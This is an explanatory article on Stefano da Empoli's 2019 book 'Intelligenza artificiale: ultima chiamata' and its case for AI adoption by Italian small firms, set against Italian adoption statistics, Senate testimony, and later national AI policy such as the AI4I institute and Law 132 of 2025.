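# Stefano da Empoli's "Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata" (2019): the case for AI adoption in Italy

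## What is the book, and how was it received?

*Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata* (2019), by Stefano da Empoli, is an Italian-language essay on what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for Italy's economic competitiveness. The title means "Artificial intelligence: last call", and the subtitle, *Il sistema Italia alla prova del futuro*, means roughly "The Italian system faces the test of the future". Italians use "sistema Italia" for the country's firms, institutions and associations, viewed as competing abroad as one body. Bocconi University's press published the book on 10 October 2019 in its Itinerari series. Some records list the publisher as Egea, the company through which the university publishes.

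Da Empoli is an economist and the president of the Istituto per la Competitività (I-Com), a think tank with offices in Rome and Brussels that he founded in 2005. His biography in I-Com's *About us* lists master's degrees in economics from Piedmont and from George Mason University in Virginia, a teaching post at Roma Tre University, and publications mainly on energy markets, infrastructure services and the governance of institutions. So he came to AI from the economics of regulation rather than from computer science. MCC Feszt's *Stefano da Empoli*, a festival speaker biography, says he belonged to the Italian government's expert group on AI between 2018 and 2020. The ministry of economic development had set up this group of 30 people at the end of 2018 to advise on a national strategy. He was therefore advising the government on AI when the book came out, so agreement between the book and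 official policy does not show that one influenced the other.

This account of the book's argument relies on four documents that summarise it rather than on the full text. They are the publisher's description; I-Com's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2019), a notice from the author's own think tank; Adecco Group's *The industrial challenge to artificial intelligence*, an interview from December 2019; and the transcript of a July 2020 parliamentary hearing in the Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2020). Da Empoli spoke at the hearing nine months after the book was published, so the transcript is evidence about the book only where he refers to it.

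### The thesis and its terms

Da Empoli's thesis, according to the publisher's description, is that Italy's most important challenge is to enable the whole economy to adopt advanced AI, at an affordable cost and with the necessary skills. He argues that Italian firms could gain five competitive advantages from AI despite the country's low level of digitalisation, starting with small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 employees that also meet a limit on turnover or assets). But this depends on institutions, civil society and business associations accepting a new responsibility. The associations have the most specific task, which is to guide their members locally through the reorganisation that AI requires, as well as lobbying for them in Rome and Brussels.

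In the interview with Adecco Group, da Empoli named skills as the main obstacle and ranked human capital well above financial investment. He said he wanted to treat AI as something that already exists rather than a future prospect, to set aside the debate over whether it is a good or bad innovation, and to be concrete where Italian public debate on technology tends to be abstract.

Da Empoli defined AI as a set of technologies that produce machines with predictive capabilities. His example was the self-driving car, which avoids accidents by predicting obstacles. This definition is narrower than the European Commission's at the time, which covered systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to reach specific goals. The Commission's wording suggests a robot or an agent, while da Empoli's describes a function that almost any business could use, since hotels have to predict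 bookings and factories have to predict when machines will fail.

Da Empoli's comparison of AI with electricity follows from both parts of the definition. He told the Italian Senate that AI is a large collection of technologies with widely varied applications, and concluded that it is a general-purpose technology, one that every sector can use and that changes how each of them works. He said that plugging into the mains seems normal for any activity, and that using AI probably would too in a few years. When Adecco Group asked whether AI was as revolutionary as the internet, he said it was more so, closer to the arrival of electricity, because it would change how things are produced.

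The argument relies heavily on the comparison with electricity. Few of the firms that gained from electricity generated any, and a country could profit from it without leading the world in turbines. If AI is similar, Italy can gain a lot without a national champion in AI. But the analogy is about how widely AI will be used, and it gives no reason to think that a small firm will find adopting AI as easy as connecting to a power line. Da Empoli's emphasis on skills suggests that it will not.

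Da Empoli told the senators that the book rests on a distinction between AI development and AI adoption. Development is the supply side, which covers research and the production of AI technology. Adoption is the demand side, the use of AI by firms and public bodies that did not build it. He said everyone would like Italy to move towards development, but for now it is mostly an adopter. Even success in research would not change the proportions much, because developers will always be a very limited share of firms, whereas in theory every firm will have to adopt AI, and many Italian firms are small or tiny.

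Development and adoption also need different policies. For development, da Empoli wanted more and better investment through European alliances, on projects large enough to reach critical mass. Adoption policy has to reach even the smallest firms, which are the most likely to struggle.

The line between adopting AI and developing it is arguably not so clear. The Italian government expected growing demand for AI from ordinary firms to create new AI start-ups, in which case adoption feeds development. The distinction is more useful for choosing policy instruments than for describing two separate economies. A grant that suits a university laboratory will do little for a furniture maker with twelve employees, even if the furniture maker later becomes the laboratory's customer.

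### The Italian debate in 2019

When the book was published, the government was already consulting the public on AI policy. Ten weeks earlier, on 31 July 2019, the Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico had issued a draft of its *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019) for comment. The strategy's basic assumption is that AI can greatly increase competitiveness.

Part of its economic case is demographic. The Politecnico di Milano had estimated that automation could replace 3.6 million Italian jobs within fifteen years, but that a shrinking labour supply and rising demand would leave 4.7 million posts unfilled over the same period. On those numbers, Italy would be about 1.1 million workers short. The ministry hoped AI would bring productivity growth closer to 1.5 per cent a year, the rate it considered necessary to keep the pension system in its existing balance.

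The draft sets nine goals. The first four are more public and private investment, stronger research, support for adoption, and better education at every level. The other five concern data, rules, public trust, public administration and international cooperation. The ministry planned about €1 billion of public money by 2025 and expected it to attract at least as much private investment. It promised particular attention to SMEs, which accounted for 78.5 per cent of employment in Italy, against an EU average of 66.4 per cent, and 67.1 per cent of value added, against 56.8 per cent.

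According to the draft, 545 of the more than 11,500 innovative start-ups and SMEs on the official register in July 2019 declared that they worked with AI. The ministry searched broadly, counting firms that listed "augmented reality" or "big data analytics". Most of the 545 were less than five years old. They are a small base for a national strategy, and the count supports da Empoli's point that there are few developers.

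So adoption, skills and small firms were all official themes before the book came out. Da Empoli added an order of priority, making adoption the main task and judging the rest by it. The ministry had listed adoption third of nine, though its numbering may not be a ranking.

The book calls for the whole productive system to adopt AI, which seems to conflict with the advice of the expert group on which da Empoli sat. A draft of the group's proposals dated 10 May 2019 asked the government to concentrate investment in five sectors. As FIRSTonline reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, the experts feared that money spread over every sector would be too little in each to give any real boost. The ministry settled on seven priority sectors, from manufacturing to public administration. In 2020, da Empoli's answer was that research needs to be concentrated, while training for firms needs to be close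 to them. This reconciles the two positions on research but leaves open how much public help firms outside the chosen sectors should expect.

### Was it the "first attempt"?

The publisher describes the book as the first attempt to understand how AI could boost Italy's competitiveness. The Adecco Group interview repeats this claim as fact, but it is wrong if taken literally.

In September 2016, three years before the book, the consulting firm Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016) presented a model, built with the consultancy Frontier Economics, of AI's effect on twelve developed economies, including Italy. The model compared the size of each economy in 2035 under current assumptions with its size once it had absorbed AI. Accenture's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* put Italian output in 2035 at $1,930 billion without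 AI and $2,157 billion with it, a gain of $227 billion, or about 12 per cent. Slides on the Pavia chamber of commerce's website (Accenture, 2016) also gave the Italian result as annual growth of 1.8 per cent by 2035.

Italy's gain was the second smallest of the twelve in proportion to its economy, ahead of only Spain's, which was about 11 per cent. Germany's was 29 per cent and Sweden's 37 per cent. Accenture attributed its results mainly to each country's ability to spread innovations through its wider economy, which is close to da Empoli's thesis. The figures deserve caution because they are projections by a firm that sells technology services. They also assume that the economy absorbs AI, which da Empoli thinks Italy has trouble doing.

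The ministry knew this work, and its July 2019 draft cites Accenture's headline estimates. On 2 October 2019, eight days before the book appeared, the American Chamber of Commerce in Italy held a morning conference called "The challenges of AI and the Italian system" at Microsoft's building in Milan. According to the programme, AmCham Italy's *Le sfide dell'AI e il Sistema Italia* (2019), the chamber had a working group on AI, with the head of Microsoft Italy as president and a McKinsey partner as secretary, and members of the group presented four areas of analysis. The programme shows that large companies were publicly working on the same question as the book, but it lists speakers rather than findings, so it cannot show that the group had measured anything.

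Da Empoli's book may well have been the first whole book on AI and Italian competitiveness, though it was not the first analysis of the subject. The publisher writes that the Italian debate had paid little attention to AI's real economic effect. The earlier official literature gives this some support, since the title of the Agency for Digital Italy's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence at the service of citizens* (2018) mentions citizens rather than firms.

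### Reception

The book's visible reception consists mostly of promotional events. I-Com lists five presentations in 2019: at the Centro Studi Americani in Rome on 14 October, in Milan on 22 October, in Turin on 9 November, in Rome again on 21 November, and in a Brussels bookshop on 10 December. The most prominent guests were at the Brussels event: Irene Tinagli, chair of the European Parliament's committee on economic and monetary affairs, and Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department. Enrico Tibuzzi, head of the news agency ANSA's European office, moderated. I-Com's notice lists the evening's themes, including the clear lead of the United States and China and how the EU and its member states should respond, but does not report either guest's opinion of the book. Their presence shows that da Empoli could bring senior officials to a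 discussion, but not that the book changed anyone's mind.

The interview of 11 December is also friendly publicity, and Adecco, a staffing company, has a commercial interest in training and skills. The interview's introduction presents a passage as something da Empoli "writes" in the book, but the passage is a translation of the publisher's description, so it is not independent evidence of what the book says. Da Empoli's answers in the interview are more useful because they are his own.

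The only notice found in a scholarly journal is Mocavini (2020), *Nota bibliografica su S. DA EMPOLI, Intelligenza artificiale*, a single page in that year's second issue of the *Rivista trimestrale di diritto pubblico*. The journal is a public law quarterly, which is a little unusual for a book about competitiveness. No newspaper reviews, printed extracts, critical essays or citations have been found.

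On 23 July 2020 da Empoli gave evidence by video link at a one-hour joint hearing of two Senate committees, one for public works and communications and the other for industry, commerce and tourism, as part of a fact-finding inquiry into AI. The ministry had published the expert group's final proposals three weeks earlier, and other members of the group had already testified. Da Empoli showed the senators a slide about his book, which he called a small advertisement, and later said the book had already backed a national AI institute of the kind the experts were now proposing. Three senators asked him about hotels, the cost of training, regional gaps and rivalry between member states. None of them mentioned the book, according to the transcript of the Senato della Repubblica. Da Empoli was the president of a think tank and a government adviser, and those two roles are enough to explain the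 invitation.

Da Empoli later wrote a book on the economics of ChatGPT, also published by Egea. Bocconi University announced it in *AI neither be overestimated nor snubbed*. He then wrote a guide to AI and competitiveness with Luca Gatto, a manager at the export-credit company Sace. Rusconi presented the guide in *Artificial Intelligence in Italian SMEs, the challenge of skills and governance* for the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. In the 2019 essay, da Empoli had called on institutions and business associations to help firms adopt AI, whereas the guide is, according to its subtitle, an operating manual for the firms themselves.

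## Why did da Empoli think Italy was behind, and why could it still gain?

Da Empoli thought Italy was weak at developing AI. He thought it was strong in some parts of adoption but poor in others. His figures come from the July 2020 Senate hearing.

### Weak development

Citing Stanford University's annual AI report, da Empoli told the Italian Senate that private companies invested $18.7 billion in AI in the United States in 2018 and $14.35 billion in China. In Europe's five largest countries, including Italy, they invested $1.255 billion, less than a tenth of either figure. According to OECD data for 2011 to mid-2018, more than half of private equity investment in European AI start-ups went to firms based in the United Kingdom, and he said the other countries, even Germany and France, received very little. Of the 41 AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) counted in 2019, 18 were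 American, 17 were Chinese and one was European.

Da Empoli thought Europe's problem was its failure to put its research potential to practical use, not the research itself. He said Europe was ahead of other regions in publications and top AI scientists, though it risked losing those scientists to the United States and Asia.

Stanford's 2019 report, which the AI Index (2021) later issued in Spanish, warns against reading such figures as a race between two countries. It describes a single ranking of countries as very difficult to produce and points to local strengths, such as Israel's high private investment per head. National totals favour large countries, but population cannot explain a fifteenfold gap, because Europe's five largest countries together have roughly as many people as the United States.

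Italy's share of the world AI market has remained small. I-Com's *Il digitale che vogliamo* (2023) put it at 2 per cent, joint eighth with Australia, against 36 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for China. The University of Padua and Infocamere, the chambers of commerce's data company, found almost 15,000 AI-focused firms in Italy in 2025, as Radiocor's *AI* reported. That looks much larger than the 545 developers in the ministry's 2019 draft, though the two counts are not comparable. The AI-focused firms were more productive than comparable companies in 2024, with median value added per worker of €50,400 against €45,900. But 93 per cent were micro-firms, which fits da Empoli's view that Italy cannot reach the necessary scale alone.

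### Strong in robots, weak in skills

He had better news on adoption. The Politecnico di Milano estimated that the Italian AI market had grown from about €80 million in 2018 to €200 million in 2019, with banking and finance well ahead of other sectors. He also showed the senators a survey in which only 9 per cent of companies did not expect to use AI, though he added that being aware of AI does not mean investing in it.

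I-Com had built an index of how ready each EU country was for AI, mostly from Eurostat figures on the use of related technologies. Italy came 13th of 28. In the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI), Italy had just slipped from 24th to 25th. Da Empoli warned the senators not to be too proud of 13th place because it was an average, and he compared it to "Trilussa's chicken", the Roman poet's joke that if one person eats two chickens and another eats none, on average they have eaten one each.

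Italy was better equipped with machinery than with skills. Italian manufacturing used more robots than the European average, even though its firms were smaller. Da Empoli acknowledged that many robots contain no AI, but he treated them as a sign of which firms would adopt it. He called Italy "objectively very far behind" in skills.

Italy's DESI rankings were similarly split. It was 24th overall in 2019, but 19th for connectivity, up seven places in a year, and 26th for skills, according to Osservatorio Agenda Digitale's *Italia digitale* (2019). More cable would have raised the overall rank without fixing the worst problem, skills. I-Com's *Reti e servizi digitali* (2019), published the same month as the book, ranked Italy 23rd on I-Com's own broadband index and also attributed the result mainly to weak digital demand.

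The two overall ranks differ largely because the indices measure different things. A country whose firms buy a lot of machinery will rank higher on an index built around technologies that firms have bought. Da Empoli told the senators that Italian innovation has relied on buying machines since the Second World War. AI may not spread in the same way, particularly if, as he argues, skills matter more than equipment.

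### The five advantages

In his interview with Adecco Group, da Empoli listed five advantages that Italian firms could use. He explained them briefly, and readers have to infer how some of them would help.

He began with the flexible organisation of Italian firms, and considered German firms much more rigid. AI requires firms to reorganise, and an owner-manager can presumably change who does what faster than a company with many departments. But some firms are flexible because they have few formal procedures, and those firms may also lack the orderly records an AI system needs.

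Da Empoli turned next to customised products. He said AI would strengthen Italian firms' ability to tailor what they make and build it more firmly into the business, but could not replace the soft skills behind it. A furniture maker might use AI to turn a client's request into a design and a cost estimate, but would still rely on someone with taste. Istat (2026), the national statistics office, lends the premise some support by connecting the country's record in industrial designs with its specialisation in goods whose appearance matters, such as furnishings and clothing.

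The third advantage he saw for Italy was its strength in business-to-business trade, where he expected most of AI's benefits. He did not say why in the interview, but his definition of AI as prediction suggests a reason, since a supplier of machines or components can gain from forecasting its customers' orders and equipment breakdowns.

The fourth was "coopetition", in which rivals also cooperate. Da Empoli said this mix underlies the Italian business model, innovation in general and AI itself. Small firms in the same district could, for example, share data, training or a specialist that none could afford alone. But a firm may be reluctant to share customer data with a nearby competitor, even if they cooperate well on other things.

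He called the fifth advantage, very cheap access to the technology, the most decisive. A small firm can rent AI through the cloud instead of building it, which removes much of the fixed cost that used to favour large companies. German and Spanish firms can rent the same services at much the same price, so cheap access helps Italy relative to other countries only because Italy has so many small firms. The advantage also depends on an open market. In the Senate, da Empoli warned that European cloud projects must not leave SMEs with higher costs or worse services, and I-Com made a similar case against protectionism in cloud computing in a study reported by LabParlamento.

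### Does technology raise revenue?

Da Empoli also gave the senators statistical evidence that technology pays. Neither Istat nor Eurostat then had a precise measure of AI use, so I-Com studied four related technologies: cloud computing, enterprise resource planning (ERP, software that runs a firm's internal processes), customer relationship management (CRM, software that tracks its customers) and big data analysis. For each, I-Com estimated how much more likely adopters were than non-adopters to be in a higher revenue class. He called the results "very significant", but the percentages were on his slides and are not in the transcript.

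The study controlled for broad sector, geographic area and firm size. In effect, it compared a northern manufacturer that uses ERP with one of similar size that does not. Size is the most important control because large firms have both higher revenue and more software, so without it the software would appear to raise revenue even if it had no effect. Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2025) found ERP in 85.9 per cent of large firms and 48.8 per cent of SMEs, and CRM in 56.5 and 21.1 per cent respectively.

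Even with all three controls, the study cannot show that adoption causes growth. A firm may buy the software because it is already successful and can afford it. A third factor may also explain both the success and the adoption, most likely human capital, the factor da Empoli himself favours. In its annual report, Istat (2026) found that firms with more graduates and qualified workers were more digitalised, more likely to innovate and more productive. Controlling for sector, location and size does not account for how well educated a firm's staff are. The study also looked at each firm's revenue class, not at whether its revenue rose after adoption. To get closer to establishing cause, I-Com would have needed to follow the same firms before and after adoption and compare them with similar firms that did not adopt.

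I-Com has since published much larger numbers. Its cloud study put the potential gain for Italian companies at up to €600 billion. Press coverage collected in I-Com's *L'impresa dell'IA* (2025) put the value of AI to SMEs at €1,300 billion in revenue. According to LineaEDP's summary, the AI study found that SMEs could double their turnover. These are estimates of potential, and I-Com's partner in the AI study, TeamSystem, sells business software and so had a commercial interest in a high estimate.

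### Did small firms catch up?

Istat now directly surveys firms with at least ten workers about their AI use. Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2023) gives figures for 2021, the earliest comparable year, and for 2023. Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2025), which covers 2024, came out in January 2025, and the edition covering 2025 came out in December 2025. Report Sardegna 24, a news site, reported Istat's 2023 figure for large firms, and TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports Eurostat's latest EU average. SMEs here are firms with 10 to 249 workers.

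| Share of firms using AI (%) | EU, all | Italy, all | Italian SMEs | Large Italian firms | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.2 | n/a | n/a | Istat |
| 2023 | 8.0 | 5.0 | under 5 | 24.1 | Istat, Report Sardegna 24 |
| 2024 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 32.5 | Istat, Istat |
| 2025 | 20.0 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 53.1 | Istat, TIM |

Italy's rate of AI adoption among enterprises was 82 per cent of the EU average in 2021, 61 per cent in 2024 and 82 per cent in 2025. The gap still grew from 1.4 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Italy ranked 18th in the EU in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, usage among enterprises doubles*. That is a worse position than I-Com's readiness index had suggested, but a better one than the DESI had.

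The gap in AI use between large firms and SMEs widened from about 20 percentage points in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 37 in 2025. In relative terms, though, the gap narrowed, as large firms were about five times as likely as SMEs to use AI in 2023 and 3.4 times as likely in 2025. Use among SMEs doubled in 2025, while use among large firms grew by about 63 per cent.

Both trends are normal when a technology is spreading and large firms start first. The gap in percentage points grows while large firms adopt quickly, then shrinks once most of them have adopted and smaller firms continue to do so. Istat found that size gaps narrowed between 2023 and 2025 for most other digital tools, which were already more widely used. So the widening AI gap means that large firms have benefited first, but it does not prove that small firms will stay behind.

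Large firms use AI more than small ones across the EU, not just in Italy. In 2023, 30.4 per cent of large EU firms and 6.4 per cent of small ones used it, according to TechRound. By 2025 the shares were 55 and 17 per cent, according to Eurostat data reported by Namirial, so the gap had grown from 24 points to 38. Large Italian firms are now within two points of their European peers. Judging by the averages, they make up only about 2 per cent of the Italian firms surveyed, so Italy's remaining shortfall is almost entirely among SMEs. This supports da Empoli's decision to focus on them.

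The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, the group he considered most at risk. Istat's business census, *Censimento permanente delle imprese 2025* (2026), released on 29 October 2026, includes firms with as few as three. Istat sent it to about 265,000 firms between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Censimento Imprese 2025* (2025). The census found AI in 23.2 per cent of firms with at least ten workers and 16.5 per cent of those with at least three, according to the government undersecretary Alessio Butti, quoted in Radiocor's *Ai*. The rate for firms with three to nine workers must therefore be below 16.5 per cent. The rise from 16.4 to 23.2 per cent is not a reliable measure of growth, because the two figures come from different surveys.

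### Did the five advantages help?

No official statistic isolates any of the five advantages, but some evidence bears on them. Flexible organisation did not put Italian firms ahead of German ones in adopting AI. In 2024 almost 20 per cent of German firms used it, against 8 per cent of Italian ones, according to Reuters' *Just 8% of Italian enterprises using AI, many people lack digital know-how* (2025). Flexibility might still help Italian firms use AI well once they have it, which adoption rates do not measure.

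The advantages in customised products and business-to-business trade should show up in factories, but so far firms have used AI mostly for office work. In 2025, 14.7 per cent of manufacturers used it, less than the average for all sectors. Among the firms using AI, Istat found that 33.1 per cent applied it to marketing and sales and 17.5 per cent to production. Only 5.9 per cent used AI that moves machines, despite Italy's strength in robots. The most common uses were extracting information from text, at 70.8 per cent, and generative AI, at 59.1 per cent. Only 20 per cent used machine learning for data analysis, which is closest to the prediction in da Empoli's 2019 definition, so the technology that spread was mostly not the kind he had described.

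The claim that access to AI is cheap has the best support. Isola (2026), in *L'AI entra nelle PMI, ma non ancora nella loro organizzazione*, reported a survey in which 69 per cent of firms had invested less than €5,000 in the previous twelve months. But 46 per cent had spent nothing on training, so low spending may reflect low commitment as well as low prices. Among firms that use AI, the share that could not name any business purpose for it rose from 15.5 per cent in 2024 to 33.4 per cent in 2025. Most of these firms had 10 to 49 workers, but so did most Italian firms in the survey. Opening an account with an AI service is cheap, and some of the growth in adoption may be little more than firms opening accounts.

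Da Empoli's claim that skills are the main obstacle holds up better. Among firms that had considered AI without adopting it, 58.6 per cent cited a lack of skills in 2025, up from 55.1 per cent in 2023. Unclear law came second at 47.3 per cent, and 43 per cent cited high costs, a large share given that AI's low cost was supposed to be decisive. But only 11.5 per cent of non-users had considered AI at all, so about three-quarters of all the firms surveyed neither used it nor had considered it. That is hard to reconcile with the survey da Empoli showed the Senate, in which nearly every company expected to use AI. It fits better with his remark to Adecco Group that small firms first need help understanding what AI could do for them.

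### The 2025 guide

*Intelligenza artificiale e competitività*, the guide da Empoli wrote with Luca Gatto, makes the same case with more conditions. It sets out eight steps for introducing AI and warns against "episodic" adoption, in which a firm tries one tool after another without changing how it works. Da Empoli and Gatto told Rusconi that the most common mistake is to see technology as the crucial issue, when organisation and training matter much more. They advise managers to start from the firm's needs, test a few projects, measure the results and extend what works.

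The authors still list flexibility, but they now say that it "can be" an essential advantage, provided that the small entrepreneur, who is almost never a technology specialist, understands what adoption requires. Coopetition also remains, in a practical form, with business associations and industrial districts sharing lessons about good practices and common mistakes. The authors now treat low cost and ease of use as part of the problem, arguing that because AI seems easy, firms spend on the tools and neglect the people who have to use them.

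The authors said that 16.4 per cent "of all Italian companies" used AI in 2025, which overstates adoption because Istat's figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers. Rusconi also asked them about an average revenue increase of 12 per cent at firms that adopt AI. They did not dispute the figure, and replied that the effect is easiest to measure in marketing and sales. This increase is far smaller than the doubling of turnover in I-Com's study with TeamSystem, but it is still not evidence that AI caused the growth, because it is not known how those firms would have done without AI.

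## What did he want Italy to do, and what was done?

Da Empoli wanted Italy to concentrate its AI research in one place and spread its training for firms as widely as possible. A laboratory benefits from having many scientists and a lot of computing power together, and its results can be used elsewhere. Training for small workshops has to be nearby, or their owners probably won't go. Most of his detailed proposals come from his July 2020 testimony to the Italian Senate. The only specific proposal he said the book had already supported was a national AI institute.

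### Research: Europe and a national institute

He told the senators that Italy would make no progress in AI development without Europe. He thought the EU had started late, in 2018, but he approved of the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, which combined investment with rules. He also wanted a partnership with the United Kingdom to continue after Brexit, because British start-ups attracted so much of Europe's AI investment. Within Italy, he backed the national institute and wanted more doctorates and more specialists whom firms could hire.

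Croatti, a senator from the Five Star Movement, asked whether Italy could still compete or would be "colonised" by technology it did not produce, with the United States in the lead. Da Empoli never answered this directly. He came closest when the chairman asked about rivalry between member states. He said the member states were cooperating fairly well, and that Europe lacked big technology companies like those of America and China but had a chance in industry if it invested more and better.

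His warning about European cloud projects suggests that he worried less about foreign technology than about bad or expensive technology. He told the senators he would be glad to have European suppliers, provided small firms did not lose out. These are a customer's concerns, but a government also has to consider what happens if a foreign supplier raises its prices or a foreign state cuts off access, which he did not discuss.

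### Adoption: hubs, associations and incentives

Da Empoli wanted to spread AI mainly through digital innovation hubs, publicly supported centres that give firms training, advice and access to digital technology. The Commission's white paper envisaged one hub specialising in AI in each member state. He thought one was not enough for a large country with so many small firms, and proposed a main hub with local branches. The branches would use existing organisations to keep costs down. They would train firms, beginning with managers, and also advise them, which he considered almost as important as training.

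Tiraboschi, a Forza Italia senator, said Germany had a single AI centre and France two or three, and asked why Italy needed branches when public money should not be wasted. Da Empoli admitted he had been unclear. He agreed with her about research, but said that the further a hub is from a firm, the less use the firm can make of it. This is plausible, though he did not say how many branches Italy needed or what they would cost. Advising firms one at a time also takes many hours of skilled work, which is hard to reconcile with a light structure.

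Business associations were to do some of this work, as part of what the publisher's description calls a new partnership between institutions, research, finance and firms. When Tiraboschi asked about a central investment for hotel-keepers, da Empoli replied that training and advice must reach even the smallest hotel, while more sophisticated AI services would need an association or a network of hotels. A thirty-room hotel has too few bookings to justify its own forecasting system, but a few hundred hotels might share one.

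He also wanted AI policy to build on Industria 4.0, the incentives for firms buying advanced machinery and software. When Croatti asked whether government measures explained Italy's progress in areas like robotics, da Empoli gave them much of the credit and said all the indicators showed their importance. He cited no comparison between firms that had used the incentives and similar firms that had not. The proposal is also in some tension with his view that human capital matters far more than financial investment, since firms can buy subsidized software without training anyone to use it.

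### Skills at three levels

In his interview with Adecco Group, da Empoli described the skills problem as one for firms, workers and education. Small firms needed someone to show them what AI could do in a business like theirs, and then support for the investment. Workers needed retraining, for which he stressed vocational courses and apprenticeships, and schools and universities had to adapt too.

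The interviewer asked about three recent policies: the Jobs Act, a labour reform of 2014 and 2015 that made dismissal easier; the Decreto Dignità, a 2018 decree that restricted fixed-term contracts; and the citizenship income, a minimum-income benefit introduced in 2019. Da Empoli said that Italy needed a 180-degree turn on work, training and education, and that the current measures did not help. He did not say what was wrong with each. The Jobs Act loosened employment rules and the Decreto Dignità tightened them, so he probably meant that none of the three gave workers the skills they would need.

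Da Empoli told the senators that every university degree course should include some AI, because lawyers, doctors and journalists would all work with it. They would have to know how to question a machine and read its results, but would not need to become experts. He thought rigid university curricula were a bigger obstacle than cost.

In the Adecco Group interview, he advised young people to concentrate on soft skills, because machines would replace the highly specialised. This seems to conflict with his call for more AI specialists. The two are consistent if Italy needs only a small elite of specialists and everyone else should stay versatile, though he did not say so.

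Tiraboschi asked him to estimate the one-off cost of closing the skills gap and the regular cost of keeping people trained through careers in which they might change occupation ten times. He had neither figure, and explained that AI training is part of a much broader need, so any estimate could easily be too low or too high. That is a fair reason for not giving a single number, but he could have offered a range with its assumptions. Skills were at the centre of his programme, and without a cost estimate the senators could not compare training with other uses of the same money.

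### The experts' proposals and later strategies

The expert group's final report of July 2020 ran to 115 pages and made 82 proposals, according to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance. The experts wanted Italy to invest in training, reform how companies train their staff and give employees access to lifelong learning. If the EU created a research body with several sites, they wanted Italy to seek the leading role in robotics and "embedded AI" (AI built into physical objects such as machines and sensors). The website scaleupitaly (2020), which covers Italian start-ups, also lists a tax credit for research and training at every level, in schools and in companies.

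Much of this resembles da Empoli's programme, which is unsurprising because he helped to write the report. The dates do not suggest that the book influenced it, since an earlier version, MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), came out in July, three months before the book. The book is about industrial competitiveness, whereas the experts presented their concern for people, society and the environment as a break with the usual focus on that subject.

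In November 2021 the government issued a new programme, *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (Governo Italiano, 2021). It had six objectives and eleven priority sectors, four more than the ministry had chosen in 2019. The first of its three areas of action was strengthening skills and attracting talent, according to the version published by Docs Italia. The government thanked a working group of nine people for drafting the programme, and da Empoli was not one of them, so the fact that skills came first suggests that many people shared his diagnosis.

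The same document counted more than 200 AI curricula at about 50 Italian universities, and a national doctorate in AI began in 2021. These programs train the specialists he wanted, but they don't give law students, for example, the few weeks of teaching they need on how to check an AI system's answers.

The Italian government's next strategy, *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, describes the experts' 2020 proposals in its introduction as an early step focused on supporting the country's productivity. If da Empoli influenced later policy, he more likely did so through those proposals, which he helped to write, than through his book.

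### The institute in Turin

Italy did get its national institute, though slowly. Turin was chosen as its seat in September 2020, six weeks after the hearing, according to newspaper articles cited in the encyclopedia entry *Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry*. Parliament provided for the institute, now called AI4I, in a 2021 law. According to AI4I's annual accounts, *Bilancio 2025* (2026), the organisation took shape in 2024 and had its first, partial year of operation in 2025.

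The state contributed €18 million to AI4I for 2025. The institute's running costs were €3.3 million, and it ended the year with €27.1 million in its treasury account, some of which it will need for an €11.8 million contract for a supercomputer and its management. A lack of money therefore didn't hold it back in 2025. It had 22 people, equivalent to fewer than 13 full-time staff, and only four of the 22 worked in research and development. Staff from the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia, an older public research institute, did many of the operational jobs.

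AI4I grew from three laboratories at the end of 2025 to 13 by August 2026, when it opened a fourth international call for laboratory heads, with a deadline of 15 December 2026. AI4I (2026) reported that the first three calls drew nearly 500 applications and that more than half of the applicants whose citizenship is known were foreign. The first three heads all came from abroad, including one from the University of California, Berkeley, and one from Germany's Fraunhofer network. Da Empoli had worried about Europe losing its best scientists, and these appointments are a small movement in the other direction.

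AI4I is also a partner in IT4LIA, the Italian member of an EU network of 19 "AI Factories", which give researchers and firms access to supercomputers and expert help. IT4LIA is the clearest example of the large European projects da Empoli asked for, although its total investment of €430 million is small compared with the American investment he had cited to the senators.

Besides doing the kind of research da Empoli wanted to concentrate, the institute runs a marketplace that introduces firms to AI suppliers. By the end of 2025 the marketplace had about 90 suppliers but had begun only about ten matches with potential customers. One partial year is not much evidence, but the imbalance is what one would expect if da Empoli was right that Italy's harder task was getting ordinary firms to use AI.

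### Hubs and business associations

In its 2019 draft, the ministry suggested that Italy's eight competence centres, which link universities with industry, were natural candidates for EU hub funding. The EU later supported a network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, and AI4I says it works with them. Italy therefore has a research institute in one city and hubs for firms, which is roughly the division da Empoli recommended, although the hubs are separate organisations rather than branches of one national AI hub.

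His idea for business associations took longer. In July 2026 AI4I announced a programme for the fashion supply chain with Confindustria Moda, the fashion industry's association. The other partners are the Politecnico di Torino and Fondirigenti, a fund that pays for managers' training, so it also fits his advice to begin with managers. In August AI4I and Unioncamere, the national union of chambers of commerce, announced a national model for speeding up AI adoption among SMEs. The chambers already have offices around the country, so they could provide the light local branches he described to the Senate. Both announcements came almost seven years after the book, and it is too early to judge the results.

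### The 2025 law and its money

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 5 commits public authorities to promoting AI in support of a productive system made up mainly of micro, small and medium-sized firms, and to encouraging an open and competitive market. These aims closely match da Empoli's programme, but the article only states principles and has no budget. It also allows public bodies to favour AI suppliers that keep strategic data in data centres in Italy, according to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). This preference covers only public purchasing, so it does not directly raise the price of cloud services for private firms, which was da Empoli's concern.

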